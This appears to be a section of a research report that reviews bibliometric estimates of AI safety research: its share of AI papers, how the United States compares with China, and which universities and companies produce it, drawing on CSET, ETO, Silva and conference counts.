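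The regions rank in the same order as in the brief's charts, except for a tie in interpretability. The brief highlights China's growth in robustness, but China's share of the adversarial cluster is well below its share of all AI papers. It is high only relative to China's shares of interpretability and reward learning. The United States' share of each of the three areas is at least 1.8 times its share of all AI papers.

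Later data show broadly the same main producers. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* reports that the United States and China led in Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters, and that at least one European country was among the top three in 13 of them. The United States also ranks first in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counts papers individually.

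### How reliable are the country comparisons?

About 39 percent of the papers in Rahkovsky and colleagues' clusters have no recorded country. The share is 18 percent among the well-connected papers that formed the original clusters, and AI papers seem to be better documented than most. If 18 percent of the adversarial cluster's papers had no country, and the table gives shares of all its papers, at least two thirds of the missing papers would have to be Chinese for China to match the United States. In interpretability, a small imbalance among the missing papers would put either the United States or the EU ahead. According to ETO, 28 percent of distinct organisations in CSET's current corpus still have no country.

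A joint paper counts once for each country involved, which raises the figures of countries that collaborate a lot. If four of ten papers are American, two are Chinese and four are by both countries, the United States gets 80 percent and China gets 60. Toner and Acharya group the United Kingdom with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so their EU line understates Europe as a whole.

The country figures also cover every paper in a cluster, whether or not it concerns safety. This makes little difference in the main adversarial examples cluster, where nearly every paper is relevant, but in reward learning a country could rank highly because of ordinary robotics research. The relevance estimates are based on English titles and abstracts, so they do not directly cover papers available only in Chinese.

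Toner and Acharya's informal search with Chinese keywords found no further clusters, so the map probably does not contain a large, separate Chinese-language literature. But the search would have missed Chinese-language papers that were scattered across other clusters or absent from the map. In Rahkovsky and colleagues' data, only 34 percent of documents with Chinese titles ended up in a cluster, compared with 58 percent of those with English titles.

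Among documents with a known country, 84 percent of the Chinese ones were placed in a cluster, compared with 80 percent of the American ones and 83 percent of those from the EU, so the map doesn't necessarily lose more Chinese research than American research. Any undercount of China is therefore probably mostly among documents with no recorded affiliation, many of which may not be research papers.

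### What caused the growth?

Toner and Acharya suggest several explanations for these patterns but tested none. They link Europe's strength in interpretability to the General Data Protection Regulation, the 2016 EU privacy law, which contains provisions on a person's right to an explanation of how their data has been processed. Lawyers disagree about whether and how this applies to machine learning, but the prospect of a legal duty may have encouraged research.

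The timing fits, but American interpretability research grew over the same period. European authors also had high shares of other fast-growing clusters in Rahkovsky and colleagues' list, including 29 percent in Gaussian processes (a statistical method) and 25 percent in relating words across languages. The privacy law probably doesn't explain either share. A proper test would compare Europe's growth in interpretability before and after 2016 with its growth in other parts of AI.

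For reward learning, CSET suggests that interest in robotics was steadier than interest in deep learning, which boomed in the 2010s. The age of the most-cited works is consistent with that. For adversarial examples, CSET asks whether the topic's prestige drew researchers away from related problems. CSET's search terms could also have produced some of the imbalance. Another possible cause is that Goodfellow and colleagues had found a way to generate adversarial examples with very little computation, and a topic with experiments that are easy to run is likely to attract papers.

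In a May 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Acharya asked what had caused the growth and how meaningful it was. The influential papers or events such as the Asilomar conference on AI might have driven it. Acharya also asked whether Chinese researchers think about these areas, and about AI safety in general, in the same terms as Western researchers. Citation counts can't show this, because two papers can cite the same work for different reasons.

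Acharya questioned how meaningful the growth was because AI research as a whole was also growing rapidly. Rahkovsky and colleagues expected each of their three matching clusters to increase its share of the world's scientific papers by at least 8 percent a year between 2020 and 2023. But that forecast is relative to all of science, so a cluster could meet it by growing only as fast as AI research.

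## What share of AI research is about safety, and which institutions produce it?

The brief's best-known number is an estimate in its conclusion that safety research may make up less than 1 percent of AI research. Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers in their eight safety clusters with the more than 1.9 million papers in all of the map's nearly 2,000 AI clusters, and found that the safety clusters made up 0.8 percent. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute repeated the estimate in its summary of the brief.

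Weighting each cluster by its relevance estimate lowers the count to about 12,700 papers, or 0.67 percent. The lower relevance figures in the brief's appendix give about 12,400 papers, or 0.65 percent. The total of 1.9 million papers needs a similar correction, because up to half the papers in an "AI cluster" can be about something else. Toner and Acharya don't say how many of the 1.9 million are about AI, but dividing by that smaller number would raise the share.

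A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out safety papers in other clusters. To reach 1 percent of 1.9 million, the field would need 19,000 relevant papers, about 6,300 more than the eight clusters contain. That is one in every 300 of the remaining papers in the AI clusters, which doesn't seem like much. Based on Toner and Acharya's own samples, the five interpretability clusters they discarded would supply about 530 of them. So "less than 1 percent" describes the eight clusters well, but the whole field's share could easily have exceeded 1 percent, even in the three areas they chose.

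CSET's broad definition of "relevant", which ignores authors' motives, raises the estimate. Removing the cluster of papers mostly about robots learning from demonstrations would lower it to about 11,200 papers, or 0.59 percent. Counting only papers with a safety motive would lower it further, though nobody has measured by how much.

The estimate also pools all years, and the AI clusters include much work from before robustness research began to grow rapidly, so safety's share of papers published in 2020 was probably higher than its share of the whole collection.

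### Counting papers one by one

CSET's later figures come from ETO's *Research Almanac*, a dashboard that avoids the problem of scattered papers by counting papers individually. It also defines AI safety much more broadly, as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, once people are using them. This includes the brief's three areas as well as unwanted bias, monitoring, testing, user training and cooperation between people and AI systems.

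ETO leaves out most work on privacy, purely philosophical arguments about fairness, and the use of AI for safety in other areas, such as crime prevention. It also excludes research agendas and studies of the research field itself.

ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to over a million papers. Staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition and agreed with the first reader 75 percent of the time.

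ETO next wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether a paper is about safety. Most relied on particular words, publication venues or dates, and 14 used groups of papers with similar titles and abstracts. No single rule is reliable, but software can combine their results to label thousands of papers approximately without anyone having to read them. ETO trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on the English-language papers that another model had identified as AI research.

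In a test against the staff's judgements, 73 percent of the papers the classifier flagged were about safety, and it found 80 percent of the safety papers. The 73 percent figure may not hold for the whole literature, because ETO drew some of the test material from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety papers are much rarer elsewhere, so a larger share of the flagged papers could be false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100 of the AI papers from 2017 to 2022 that weren't about safety, it would add about 13,000 papers to the count.

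For those years, ETO counted about 30,000 safety papers out of 1.34 million AI papers, or 2.2 percent. The next edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety papers for 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2 percent because AI research as a whole had also grown.

The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American papers and gives the American share as 21 percent, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about two million AI papers. Safety's share would then be a little under 3 percent. Both totals come from rounded figures, so the rise from 2 percent is approximate.

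Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* brought the 2 percent figure to a wider audience. It also reported that safety accounted for 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1 percent of Chinese ones, and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent supporter of AI safety work. CSET's funding is relevant because people use the 2 percent figure to argue for more spending on safety, although ETO's broad definition makes the field look larger.

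Toney and Probasco got a far higher number with a looser method. They found that 14 percent of AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 322,209 papers, used at least one of their 13 words associated with trustworthy AI. They used this count only as a first step towards finding clusters, not to estimate the size of the field.

### Safety at the leading conferences

Two counts from 2026 use a narrower definition and cover only major conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most prominent work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva argues that safety research ignores harm to Black people. The paper therefore uses the definition of safety that large AI companies tend to use, which focuses on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse and loss of control.

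A language model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second model in the same family then reread the papers in the safety and ethics classes and removed those where safety or ethics was only a minor concern. This left 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent.

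To check the first step, Silva gave a sample to a model from a different developer. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper and 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim. A human reader reviewed the 34 disagreements about aims and sided with the original model in 29 of them.

A separate count covers 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. It shows a similar rise, from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 papers, not including NeurIPS). Both counts are good evidence that this kind of research has grown quickly. But they could easily share mistakes, because all three conferences are also in Silva's sample and both counts used DeepSeek language models and nearly the same four classes.

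The two counts differ on what the early safety papers studied. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work already made up 56 percent of safety papers in 2020, and fell to 33 percent by 2025 as researchers turned to attacking and restricting language models. Both counts include very few safety papers from 2020, so a few papers could change the order. The difference may also arise because Silva counts attacks on language models as safety but attacks on ordinary image classifiers as reliability.

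By that rule, much of the brief's largest cluster would not be safety research. Silva's 0.5 percent for 2020 is close to the brief's 0.67 percent, but the two figures are based on largely different papers.

Silva's comparison with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* shows how much the definition of safety can change which papers are counted. That study used a broad definition that includes robustness and testing. Silva matched 1,882 papers it had classed as safety and found that only 27 percent were in the safety class under the narrow definition. Another 31 percent were under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning. The overall shares are still almost the same. The broad study has 2,874 papers that matched only its safety keywords, or 2.8 percent of its 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, and Silva has 2,182, or 3.1 percent.

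| Count | What counts as safety | Papers covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, adjusted for relevance | Three technical areas, in eight clusters | AI clusters, all years to about 2021 | 0.65–0.67% |
| ETO | Broad, including bias and testing | English AI papers, 2017–2022 | 2.2% |
| ETO, latest edition | The same | English AI papers, 2019–2024 | just under 3% (inferred) |
| Toney and Probasco | Any of 13 common words | English AI papers, 2010–2021 | 14% |
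| Silva | Narrow, mostly about highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2020 | 0.5% |
| Silva | The same | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |

The conference shares don't apply to AI research in general. A large part of the wider literature uses AI in fields such as medicine, where few authors would be working on misalignment. That probably explains why a narrow definition of safety research gives 6.4 percent at conferences while a broad one gives less than 3 percent overall.

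### The United States and China after 2021

The United States led in all three areas in the brief, and it still leads in ETO's broader count. From 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 11,829 safety papers and Chinese authors to 6,772. Germany (2,588), the United Kingdom (2,471) and India (2,327) followed.

China is catching up with the United States in number of safety papers. Between 2019 and 2024, its yearly output grew by 365 percent, compared with 66 percent for the United States. If both grew at a steady rate, American authors published about 2,500 safety papers in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100.

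The reported American share of all safety papers fell from 40 percent in the 2017–2022 edition to 30 percent in the next and 21 percent in the latest, but much of this fall is probably not real. The middle edition's 30 percent share of 45,000 papers is about 13,500 American papers, while the latest edition has only 11,829. American output was growing, so the number should have risen when 2024 replaced 2018, which was the only change in the period covered.

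The fall in the United States' share is more likely due to a growing number of papers with no recorded country than to faster growth in other countries. If other countries had outgrown the United States, China, the largest of them, should have gained some of the lost share, but its share was 12 percent in all three editions.

ETO updated its data sources and its method of identifying authors' organisations in October 2025, and describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. One of those sources is OpenAlex, an open database of publications. According to Jahn, users reported that OpenAlex lost some affiliation data after a new version came out in November 2025. ETO has not said whether this affected its figures, but it could help explain them.

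The ratio between the two countries' shares is more reliable, provided the gaps affect both about equally. The United States had 3.3 times China's share in the first edition, 2.5 times in the second and 1.75 times in the third. Among the most-cited 10 percent of papers from each year, the ratio fell from 2.9 to 1.9. So the American lead has probably shrunk, though by less than the drop from 40 to 21 percent suggests. All these figures leave out papers published only in Chinese.

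### Universities and companies

In the brief, Toner and Acharya counted papers only by country and region, not by institution, so everything known about institutions comes from later work that uses different definitions.

ETO's ten most prolific institutions for 2019 to 2024 are mostly universities:

| Institution | Safety papers | Papers in the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 |
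| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | outside the top ten |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | outside the top ten |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 |

Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (75) and the University of Washington (73) complete the top ten for highly cited papers.

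No institution dominates AI safety research. The ten institutions with the most safety papers produced at most about 8 percent of the roughly 56,000 total, and less if they wrote any of them together. Highly cited work is more concentrated, with up to 18 percent coming from the ten institutions that produced the most of it. A third of Google's safety papers are among the most cited, compared with a quarter of Tsinghua's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

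In AI research as a whole, by contrast, the five largest producers from 2017 to 2022 were all Chinese institutions, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The safety ranking is not very stable, though. The previous edition ranked Google first, and Tsinghua was the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States. Google has since fallen to seventh. A one-year change in the period covered is unlikely to explain that drop, so ETO's new way of identifying organisations may be responsible.

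After Google and Microsoft, the most prolific companies are IBM (241 papers), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124). Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu complete the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic, both well known for safety research, are not in the top ten. Their papers may be influential, but the two companies publish too few to rank alongside large companies under such a broad definition. ETO doesn't combine subsidiaries with their parent companies, so Google's total may leave out some of its divisions.

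Research in the 18 clusters that Toney and Probasco selected is just as spread out across institutions. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 3* examines the ten most active institutions in each cluster and reports over 100 different institutions across the 180 places. The leaders include Google and MIT, but also less famous institutions. EURECOM, a French engineering school and research centre, leads a cluster on privacy in speech data. Nanyang is in the top three for two clusters, one on training models without pooling people's data and one on marking neural networks to show who owns them.

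AI companies are more prominent under a narrower definition of safety research. In the count of the three leading conferences, Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These companies often contribute to papers that other organisations lead. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, fewer than MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (48), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46).

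Most of the recent growth in safety research at the three conferences has come from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation, programme or funder on a list of those active in safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The true number is somewhat higher, because the search missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but that would not change the trend.

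*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) seems to contradict this, concluding from a comparison of companies and universities that a handful of AI companies dominate research on safety and reliability and have an outsized influence on other work. But it looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images, and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. A few companies can lead safety research on generative AI while universities write most of the papers in ETO's much wider field.

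### Research that companies don't publish

All these counts include only public papers. ETO says it cannot know how much research companies and armed forces do not publish, or how including that work would change its figures. The conference counts miss even more, since they exclude preprints, workshop papers and company reports.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found only 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It found few or none on some topics, including risks from interactions between AI systems and designing systems to be safe from the start. The companies may have neglected those topics or worked on them without publishing.

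The gap may have grown since the brief was published. Semafor reported that large technology companies began to publish less after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as AI became more commercially valuable. A fall in a company's paper count since then could therefore reflect greater secrecy as easily as less safety research.
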